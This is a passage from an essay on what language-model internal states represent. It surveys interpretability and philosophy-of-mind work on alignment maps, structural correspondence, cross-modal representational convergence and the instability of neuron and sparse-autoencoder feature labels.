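The other task used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable that records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was 100% accurate even on models with random weights.

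These random networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them, which makes the experimental results more troubling. The right answers must have come largely from the alignment maps, which the researchers had trained to produce them. A high score therefore does not show that a network uses the algorithm unless there is some limit on what the map may do.

### Allowing only simple maps

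An obvious limit is to allow only simple maps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build this into a definition. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input data, and f the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

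φ(w) = g(f(α(w))).

In other words, reading the activations with g gives approximately the same result as describing the world with φ. Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise one could choose any g and define φ as whatever makes the equation true.

Li and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. Here φ is a person's judgement of the reviewer's feelings, and g reads the value of that neuron. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could read it from the input data, and emergent only if none could read it from the output. It is causal if changing it predictably changes some aspect of the output. For example, the network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive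 ones when they fixed it at one.

Requiring the maps to be linear blocks the theorem. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this reasoning appealing but say they cannot turn it into a formal justification. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have done part of the task. They would also miss anything a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting maps to linear ones may hide what a network does, but without that restriction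 researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

Even a justified restriction would not determine what the states are about. "Is north of" and "has more inhabitants than" are both simple, so the restriction excludes neither in the three-token example. Li and colleagues also include the world and a description of it in their definition, and they suggest that "simple" may have to mean whatever a person can reasonably understand. That is sensible for an experimenter, but it relies on the human concepts that the closed-system view would have to do without.

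### Preferring natural properties

David Lewis replied to Putnam that some interpretations are better than others because they assign words to more natural properties. Being a cat is a more natural property than being on an arbitrary list, because cats are really similar to one another. Newman had already considered a similar defence of Russell, that only "real" relations should count. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes his verdict that this defence ends up relying on a "much less tenable" distinction between trivial and important relations. The article instead proposes ranking a relation lower if someone could construct it only by starting from an earlier theory.

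Both proposals work well against relations that exist only as lists of pairs. But neither can choose between a city's latitude and its population, since both properties are equally natural and inhabitants can be counted without a theory of latitude. Naturalness also cannot decide whether a model's "water" refers to H2O or to XYZ on Twin Earth, since both are natural kinds of liquid. Moreover, naturalness is a fact about the world, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that the model and its training data are enough. The concession is fairly small, because the same standard of naturalness would apply to every model, and an interpreter could use it without investigating each model's surroundings.

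### Requiring that the system use the correspondence

Some philosophers think that an internal structure represents something partly because the two correspond. A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in some domain. The standard example is a rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots are strongly connected, so the network works like a map. In some models of route planning, the rat uses this map to find short cuts.

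Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that structural correspondences are too common to give states content by themselves. He adds that the system must exploit the correspondence, which requires two things. First, later processing must respond to the relevant relations between the system's states. The shades of a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in their surroundings, but this would not give the neurons content, because nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

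Language models seem to meet the condition about processing in at least some cases. Williams describes an experiment in which adding a vector to a model's activations led it from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and adding the same vector led it from other countries to their capitals. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model's answer depended on a relation between activations.

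It is harder to judge whether success depends on the correspondence, because the answer varies with the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people were likely to write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses training history to decide which standard applies. A model that has only been pretrained succeeds by producing probable text, but if later training on human ratings has rewarded true answers, it succeeds by giving those.

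A model whose task is to produce probable text might still do so by tracking the world. To find out whether a model does this, Williams proposes adjusting its activations to fit either the facts or the statistics of words more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The test requires cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the country's capital.

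Unlike simplicity and naturalness, this requirement can settle whether the model's states represent latitude or population. Suppose developers rewarded a model for answers about X, Y and Z that agreed with the cities' latitudes. The model's success would then depend on latitude, and on Williams's account its states could represent latitude. But, as with the developers on Earth and Twin Earth, checking the same strings against populations would have produced the same weights. The interpretation therefore depends on what the developers were checking, and Williams himself says that success depends on facts outside the model.

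### Judging maps by how well they generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, but deny that every such alignment explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict how the network will respond to new inputs. If a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces are alike, one possible explanation is that the child has a general way of judging sameness. This predicts that the child can also compare two arrows. If the child can't, the explanation was wrong or at least too broad.

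Sutter and colleagues' results give this proposal some support. Their maps worked on new texts with names from the training data, such as Juana and Kristi, but accuracy was low when all the names were new. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Geiger and colleagues also say that suitable maps were strikingly difficult to learn. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first item, but in the Pythia experiments maps reached 100% accuracy even on random networks. The difficulty of learning a map is therefore a poor safeguard, and testing it on new names is a much better one.

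Generalisation suits the closed-system view better than the other replies do, because a researcher can test it by running the model on more inputs. Such tests can show that one algorithm describes a network better than another, but they cannot distinguish between interpretations that make the same predictions. For example, the model produces the same tokens for every prompt whether X stands for Oslo or Berlin.

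The algorithm for comparing pairs has the same ambiguity as the artificial language of T and F. If "matches" and "differs" were swapped in both inner variables, the comparison would still give the same answer for every input. The way the variables depend on the inputs determines which labels are right, so an interpreter has to know what the inputs are. Geiger and colleagues openly assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask only how the states in between acquire theirs. For a model whose inputs are strings of text, that assumption takes for granted what is in dispute.

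### What Chalmers adds to mechanism

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks what it would take to describe a system in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He calls this propositional interpretability. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that records a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will achieve it.

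A list of active concepts is not enough to pick out a single interpretation. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves open whether the model believes it, wants it or is only supposing it. Chalmers also warns that a feature active when a model flatters people might reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a concept of flattery.

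Chalmers starts from the computational facts about a system, which for a neural network include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. To get from these to attitudes, an interpreter also needs a theory of what gives internal states their content, and any facts about the environment that the theory makes relevant. Most such theories explain content by the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. He thinks that explanations based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that explanations based on use often leave the content indeterminate. Nobody has a complete theory, so even perfect knowledge of a model's mechanism would not yet let anyone produce a thought log.

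Chalmers recognises that needing environmental facts is a difficulty, and suggests that interpreters could sometimes use narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. An interpreter could log a belief about "the clear liquid around here" instead of a belief about water. This would often be enough to predict what the model will do, and is probably the best option for keeping interpretation inside the model. But "here" picks out a place only if the model has a location or a community to speak from. "Clear" and "liquid" can also be reinterpreted in the same way as X, Y and Z, unless something outside the model's relations fixes what they mean.

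## Whether structure learned from text matches the structure of the world

Even if relations alone can't fix what a model's states are about, the relations a model learns from text might match the relations among real things. Someone who already knew about those things could then line up the two structures and use one to interpret the other. Whether the structures match is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by comparing language models with human colour vision, with people's ratings of what they see and do, and with models trained on images.

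### Colour words and colour codes

Colour is a good test case because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. The CIELAB colour space gives each colour coordinates for its lightness and its position on two scales, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly reflects how different they look.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared CIELAB with the vectors that language models compute for one-word colour names. In one of their methods, representational similarity analysis, they measured the distance between each pair of colours in CIELAB and between the model's vectors for their names, then calculated how well the two sets of distances correlated. Orange looks more like red than like blue, so a model that matched human vision would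 have a vector for "orange" closer to the one for "red" than to the one for "blue". The researchers found a significant match, which was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

A model could produce some of this match from memory, since many web pages have tables that pair colour names with numerical codes. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, designed a test in which memorised pairs would not help. They used 367 colour names with their RGB codes, which state how much red, green and blue light a colour contains. Each prompt gave the model 63 names with their codes, covering six basic colours and 57 colours close to one of those six, such as shades of red. The model then had to name the colour for a code from another part of the colour space, such as navy blue.

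In some trials, the researchers rotated all the codes around an axis, which gave each name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. A model that had only memorised that (255, 0, 0) is red would do badly in these trials. In other trials, they assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed the pattern. They ran similar tests on compass directions and on words such as "left" and "top", using grids of zeros in which the position of a single 1 showed the direction. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers from GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

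| Words tested | Real pairing | Rotated pairing | Random pairing | Guessing among the words tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

The four smaller GPT-2 models never scored above 14%. GPT-3 did almost as well with the rotated codes as with the real ones, so it was not just relying on memorised pairs. The marking was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but even GPT-3's wrong answers tended to be close. Its answers averaged 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a randomly chosen colour name. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its modest scores are weak evidence about current models.

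The rotation test also partly supports the permutation argument, which holds that many interpretations fit the same relations. GPT-3 handled the rotated codes as well as the real ones, so the structure it had learned fits both. Only the examples in the prompt showed which codes went with which names. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods when someone points east and calls it north. A walker who believes them will conclude that west is south, because she knows how the directions relate to one another but not where they lie. The colour codes and grids were also text themselves, and Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that they could test only concepts that people can write down in this way, which excludes most of what people perceive.

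### Ratings of what people see, feel and do

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, following the same instructions as the people who had already rated them. Six features concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso. The other seven included how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is.

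People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well each model's ratings correlated with each person's against how well people's ratings correlated with one another's. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
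| Neither sensory nor motor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, and neither reached the human benchmark on any sensory or motor feature. GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people's ratings link closely to sight, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. These results are consistent with images helping, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and their developers have not published enough detail to isolate the effect of images.

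Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor match on motor features. People may seldom write about how they move, in which case more or better text could close the gap. Or motor concepts may depend on having a body, in which case no amount of text would be enough. Only the second would be a problem in principle for learning from text, and the ratings are consistent with both. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far anyone can separate language from sensory experience as sources of knowledge, given how much sensory information language itself may contain.

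The word lists also make the comparison harder, because many words have several meanings and a list does not show which one a rater had in mind. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, therefore asked people to rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, so that "table" might mean a piece of furniture in one and a set of data in another. They report that GPT-4's ratings of words in context agreed reasonably well with people's. Their raters agreed with one another less about actions than about the senses, so even a perfect model would probably match individual people less well on actions.

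A model's ratings may also fail to show what it has learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, no better than chance. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a specific task) using human ratings of 2,358 words. On a separate set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's pattern of distances and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's match on motor features also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

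The model improved on words whose ratings it had not seen, so it must have combined the ratings with information it already had about those words. This suggests that it had learned more about the senses in earlier training than its first answers showed. But fine-tuning with a question-answering task about the senses produced only small gains, and none on five of the 11 features, so the model may have learned mostly how to use one rating scale. The ratings also came from people with bodies, which makes them an outside source of information, like the labelled colours in Patel and Pavlick's prompts.

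### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Another way to test whether text reflects the world is to compare a language model with one trained on other data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Under the hypothesis, texts and images are like different shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could infer the structure of that world from either.

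If this were true, it would help a defender of the closed-system view, because text alone could then lead a model to the same structure as photographs do. The main evidence came from a measure of whether two models treat the same items as neighbours. It works like this:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, so that each item has one vector in each model.
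3. For each item, find the 10 other items whose images have the closest vectors, and the 10 whose captions do.
4. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by 10.
5. Average the result over all 1,024 items.

If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, the score for that item is |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. Two unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) for a collection of n items, which is just under 0.01 here. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models, and took this trend as a sign of convergence.

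The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one widely used pair of models, which means that an item's two lists of ten shared between one and two items on average. That is about 14 times what chance would produce, but far from a shared representation. The case for convergence therefore depended on the trend continuing.

### Correcting for the size of the models

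In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that part of the apparent convergence came from the models getting bigger. Larger models use longer vectors, and some measures give higher similarity scores to longer vectors even when they are unrelated. One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. It depends on how strongly the numbers in one model's vectors vary with those in the other's. If the vectors for n items are pure noise, with lengths d₁ and d₂ in the two models, the total squared covariance between them has an expected value of d₁d₂/(n − 1) rather than zero. The chance level for neighbour overlap does not depend on vector length.

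Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. The more comparisons they make, the higher the best score will be by luck alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their own captions, and calculated the best score again. After many shuffles, they took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded as a threshold τ. A real score s then became

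(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s was below τ. For example, if τ is 0.30, a score of 0.40 falls to 0.14, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that shared a complete structure would also share their neighbourhoods.

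### Comparing millions of images

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 Wikipedia images, for example, the ten closest to a picture of a car may simply be other vehicles. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with much larger collections. As they added items, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models found different ones. In their example, the vision model's neighbours are cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car.

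With 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so size alone does not explain such a steep fall.

The agreement between text and images stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, always using the nearest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 items, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. The original test also used about 1%, with ten neighbours out of 1,024 items. This suggests that what Gröger and colleagues call local structure is fairly coarse.

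Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows, could explain the disagreement. They used a model to write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions made text and vision models more similar, but only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that length, the correlation between the text and vision models' patterns of distances was 51–58% of the correlation between two good vision models. On CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences among items, the figure was 83–92%.

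The trend towards better agreement between language and vision models also weakened when the researchers tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. Recent models did better than older ones on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but matched vision models less closely than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued for two measures of how well a model predicts text.

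Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, which means the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's *Umwelt* consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's of echoes. In their view, text models and image models have overlapping *Umwelten*, which share broad categories but differ in how the details are arranged.

When they added several captions for each image, agreement fell because the caption nearest to a given one was often another description of the same image, which had no counterpart among the images. This drop reflects the measure more than the models, since a measure designed for one caption per image cannot distinguish such a mismatch from a real difference between models. Real data usually have the same problem, because many sentences can describe one scene and many scenes can fit one sentence.

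### Whether models converge on a global structure

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction for size may have removed a real trend toward global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest in layers whose vectors vary in many independent directions. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items and took the best score over all layers, the result was close to the highest chance level of any layer. If that level grows with model size faster than the real score does, the correction can turn an upward trend into a downward one.

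For the LLaMA-1 family of models, the correction reversed the trend, from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of each model on its own, which suggests that the method caused it. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

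Two models could share more structure than CKA detects. Suppose the distances from "cat" to "dog", "horse" and "car" are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 4 and 9 in another. The models agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple model of learning when two learners learn the same relation through different training objectives. CKA would then score them below perfect similarity, even though they agree on every comparison of distances.

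The same distinction applies to the fall in neighbour overlap in large collections. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million items than among 1,024, so Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale. This explains why Koepke and colleagues and the original study got such different numbers, but the disagreement about details still matters, because a shared model of reality would have to include them.

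Shi and colleagues have another result that bears on the view that meaning lies in relations inside the model. Some networks can stretch their internal vectors and then undo the stretch in the last step, leaving every output the same. They prove that in a simple network of this kind, under an idealised form of ordinary training, the random starting values help to determine the stretch. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with different distances between internal vectors. More data does not remove this difference, but a common technique that penalises large weights does. Several of their predictions failed for more realistic networks, so the proof is mainly a reason for caution about tying meaning to distances. If the distances among a model's states fixed what they meant, two models that learned the same things and gave the same answers could still differ in meaning. Someone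 who thinks meaning lies in internal relations might do better to rely on a coarser one, such as which states are neighbours.

### Translating without paired examples

If two models have similar enough structures, a computer should be able to match them without being shown which items correspond. Rishi Jha and colleagues did this for pairs of text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), with a method called vec2vec. It works on embeddings, which in this case are single vectors that stand for whole passages of text, as search engines use them. The method has four main parts:

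1. One model turns a set of texts into vectors, and another model does the same with a different set, so there are no matching pairs to learn from.
2. A translator network learns to turn vectors from either model into a shared intermediate form, and from there into vectors for the other model.
3. A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and training adjusts the translator until the second network can no longer do so.
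4. Training also penalises the translator if a vector does not return close to its starting point after a round trip, or if translation changes which vectors are similar to each other.

The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones for the best pairs of models, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In some tests, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled texts without a mistake. This is much stronger evidence of shared structure than an overlap of one or two neighbours in ten, but both models learned from text, often from similar text.

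The results for text and images are more limited. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match image categories with their names using only the distances among the images and the distances among the words. These distances should line up when the pairing is right. Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best models matched up to 100% of the categories correctly. The researchers then used a faster method to build an image classifier without any labelled examples. It correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a standard ten-category set, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

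A few known pairs make the task easier. Ramidi and Scharp also describe a study of early word learning by Aho and colleagues, in which a program tried to match two new words to two new images by comparing their similarities to words and images it had already linked. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known links and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

Koepke and colleagues point out that unpaired matching of images and text has worked only in restricted settings, with up to about 100 categories, and does not scale to realistic data. Their own results may explain this, because text and image models agree best at the level of whole categories, such as dogs and trucks. The matching experiments therefore tested the most favourable case.

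### What matching shows about the permutation argument

Two structures can be matched in more than one way if they are symmetric, but vec2vec's success shows that real embedding spaces can be irregular enough for a computer to find the right match without any examples of matching points. A researcher who understood one text model could therefore use it to interpret another.

The permutation argument is about what the vectors refer to, and a match between two text models does not settle that. Suppose someone reinterprets the first model so that every vector for a text about Oslo is about Berlin instead, and reassigns every other city in a similar way. They can reinterpret the second model in the same way, and vec2vec will translate between the two just as accurately as before. People can use one model to interpret the other only if something besides the match connects at least one of them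 to cities.

Photographs of dogs are connected to actual dogs, because light from those dogs produced them. If a computer matches the word "dog" with a group of vectors from those photographs, an interpreter has a good reason to think that the word is about dogs rather than trucks. This helps with interpreting a language model, but it relies on photographs, which are not part of the model or its training text, so it does not support the claim that an interpreter can do without outside facts.

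Photographs also do not settle every question about reference. Water and its counterpart on Twin Earth would look the same in photographs, so an image model would give them the same vectors. Matching a language model's vector for "water" with those vectors would not show which liquid the word refers to.

### Agreement about things that do not exist

Agreement between models is not enough to show that they have captured reality, because a language model and an image model would probably also agree about things that don't exist. Stories describe dragons as large, scaly and winged, and artists paint them that way, so both models might place dragons near dinosaurs. A better explanation for this agreement is that both models learned from the work of people who know the same stories.

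A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the stories and paintings are real and the models have correctly learned what they are like. That is true, but it makes the models' agreement about horses harder to interpret. If the shared structure for dragons reflects only how people depict them, the shared structure for horses might too. Real horses helped cause the texts and pictures, but the similarity between the two models would look the same if they had not.

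Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure, including systems trained on sound and on recordings of brain activity. They call this the Representational Alignment Hypothesis. However, they reject the idea that the shared structure must belong to a fundamental level of reality. They discuss three other possible sources:

- the algorithms that turn data into vectors;
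- the way human brains process information;
- the environment on Earth, where all the data come from.

Some of the evidence they cite is also much weaker than the rest. In one study, researchers recorded people's brain activity while they listened to stories. The pattern of similarities among brain responses to words correlated at only about 0.09 with the corresponding pattern in a language model. That may be above chance, but it is little evidence that the brain and the model have the same structure.

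A structural match also does not show which information a model uses. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) counts an internal state as representing something if the state carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to behave reliably in relation to it. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. When someone uses the map to find their way, it represents the streets and not the ink. Similarly, the structure that models share may carry information about horses, human perception and how people write captions. Agreement between models cannot show which of these a given model uses, and Yetman does not settle whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

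A better test is to compare words with measurements of the world. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues that compared the chemistry of thousands of substances with the words people use for their smells, such as "citrus" and "woody". Substances with similar chemistry tended to get similar descriptions. A program given only the chemistry could predict the kind of description with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. People do not decide what molecules are like, so this match cannot come just from shared stories. It suggests that a model trained on such descriptions could learn something about chemistry, though only about the differences that people can smell.

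The match between colour words and CIELAB must be interpreted with the same care, because CIELAB describes how colours look to people. Violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people see hues as a circle in which violet leads through purple back to red. A language model whose colour words reproduce that circle has learned a structure that is true of human vision but not of the wavelengths of light. If animals with different colour vision could write, a model trained on their texts would presumably arrange its colour words differently.

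## Whether a feature's label holds beyond the data used to find it

A feature's label may be right for the texts that a researcher read before writing it and wrong for others. Three bodies of data affect the result:

- **The model's training data** shaped the feature and whatever the model does with it.
- **The decoder's training data** is the text that a researcher uses to train a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE). It affects which directions in the activations the researcher finds.
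- **The labelling examples** are the few texts that a person or another model reads before writing the label.

The model's training data, the SAE's training data and the examples used to label features often come from different places. Someone might study GPT-2, which learned from one collection of web pages, with an SAE trained on a later collection, and write each label after reading a few dozen sentences. If a label fails because of the SAE's data or the labelling examples, that is a problem for anyone trying to interpret the model in practice, but it is not evidence against the closed-system view, which concerns only the model and its own training data.

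### One neuron in four text collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the examples used to choose it. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a Google model from 2018, and recorded a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer for each sentence. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They interpreted a neuron, their term for one of the 768 numbers, by reading the ten sentences in a collection that gave it the highest values.

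The top sentences for neuron 221 among the Quora questions were about what particular songs meant. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

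The researchers then annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen for a neuron or at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions showed patterns in 82% of sets, about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a neuron wasn't evidence that BERT used that neuron as a unit.

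This is partly because the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. Sentences with nearby vectors also tend to be alike, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction may share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global directions, which make a concept more common from any starting point, from dataset-level directions, which do so only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. To look for both, they divided each of four datasets into five bands by a BERT neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT does have some global directions,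 but most patterns found in one dataset did not hold in all of them.

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and novels. Two of the conflicting labels for neuron 221 came from these same kinds of text, so unfamiliar text cannot explain why those two labels conflict.

### How the mix of examples changes a label

A label can also change because the proportions of the examples change. Suppose a unit fires (becomes active) on 80% of song titles and 10% of chemical names. If a collection contains t titles and c chemical names, the share of the unit's firings that are on titles is

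0.8t / (0.8t + 0.1c).

| Collection | Firings on titles | Firings on chemical names | Titles' share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 titles, 1 chemical name | 80 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 100 titles, 100 chemical names | 80 | 10 | 88.9% |
| 1 title, 100 chemical names | 0.8 | 10 | 7.4% |

A researcher with the first collection would call it a song-title unit, while a researcher with the last would call the same unit a chemistry unit that sometimes misfires. They could avoid the disagreement by reporting how often it fires on each kind of text, but only if they had thought to include chemical names.

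A defender of the closed-system view could say that the right proportions are those of the model's training data. This answer is definite but not very plausible. If the developers had added a chemistry database to that data, and the trained unit had still fired at the same rates with the same effects on the output, it would be odd to say that the unit now stood for chemicals.

Even the correct rates don't settle what the label should be. The unit might stand for song titles and be wrong about some chemical names, or it might stand for "song title or chemical name" and never be wrong about either. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which is associated above all with Jerry Fodor. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, illustrates it with someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If a mental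 state represents whatever it is correlated with, this person's state represents "horse, or cow at night", and the person has made no mistake.

The dialogue's main answer appeals to the history of selection or training, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. An interpreter would then have to study what training rewarded as well as when the unit fires. A unit that seems to have several meanings might turn out to have one meaning and a high error rate. But pretraining rewards predicting the correct token, and firing on chemical names may have helped the model do that too. If so, the training history would not show that those firings were errors.

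A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes a different test, in which taking the cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. The same test could work for the song-title unit. If the unit fires on "sodium chloride" and this makes words like "album" and "lyrics" more probable, the model is treating a chemical as a song. If words about chemistry become more probable instead, "song title" is too narrow a label. This test is better than counting firings because it measures how the unit affects the model's output, but the experimenter still has to know that sodium chloride is a chemical.

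### Features that change with the random seed

SAEs were meant to be better units of analysis than single neurons, but the features an SAE learns can depend on the random seed used to start its training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some feature there pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

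On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. An interpreter who kept only stable features would therefore lose mostly labels about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

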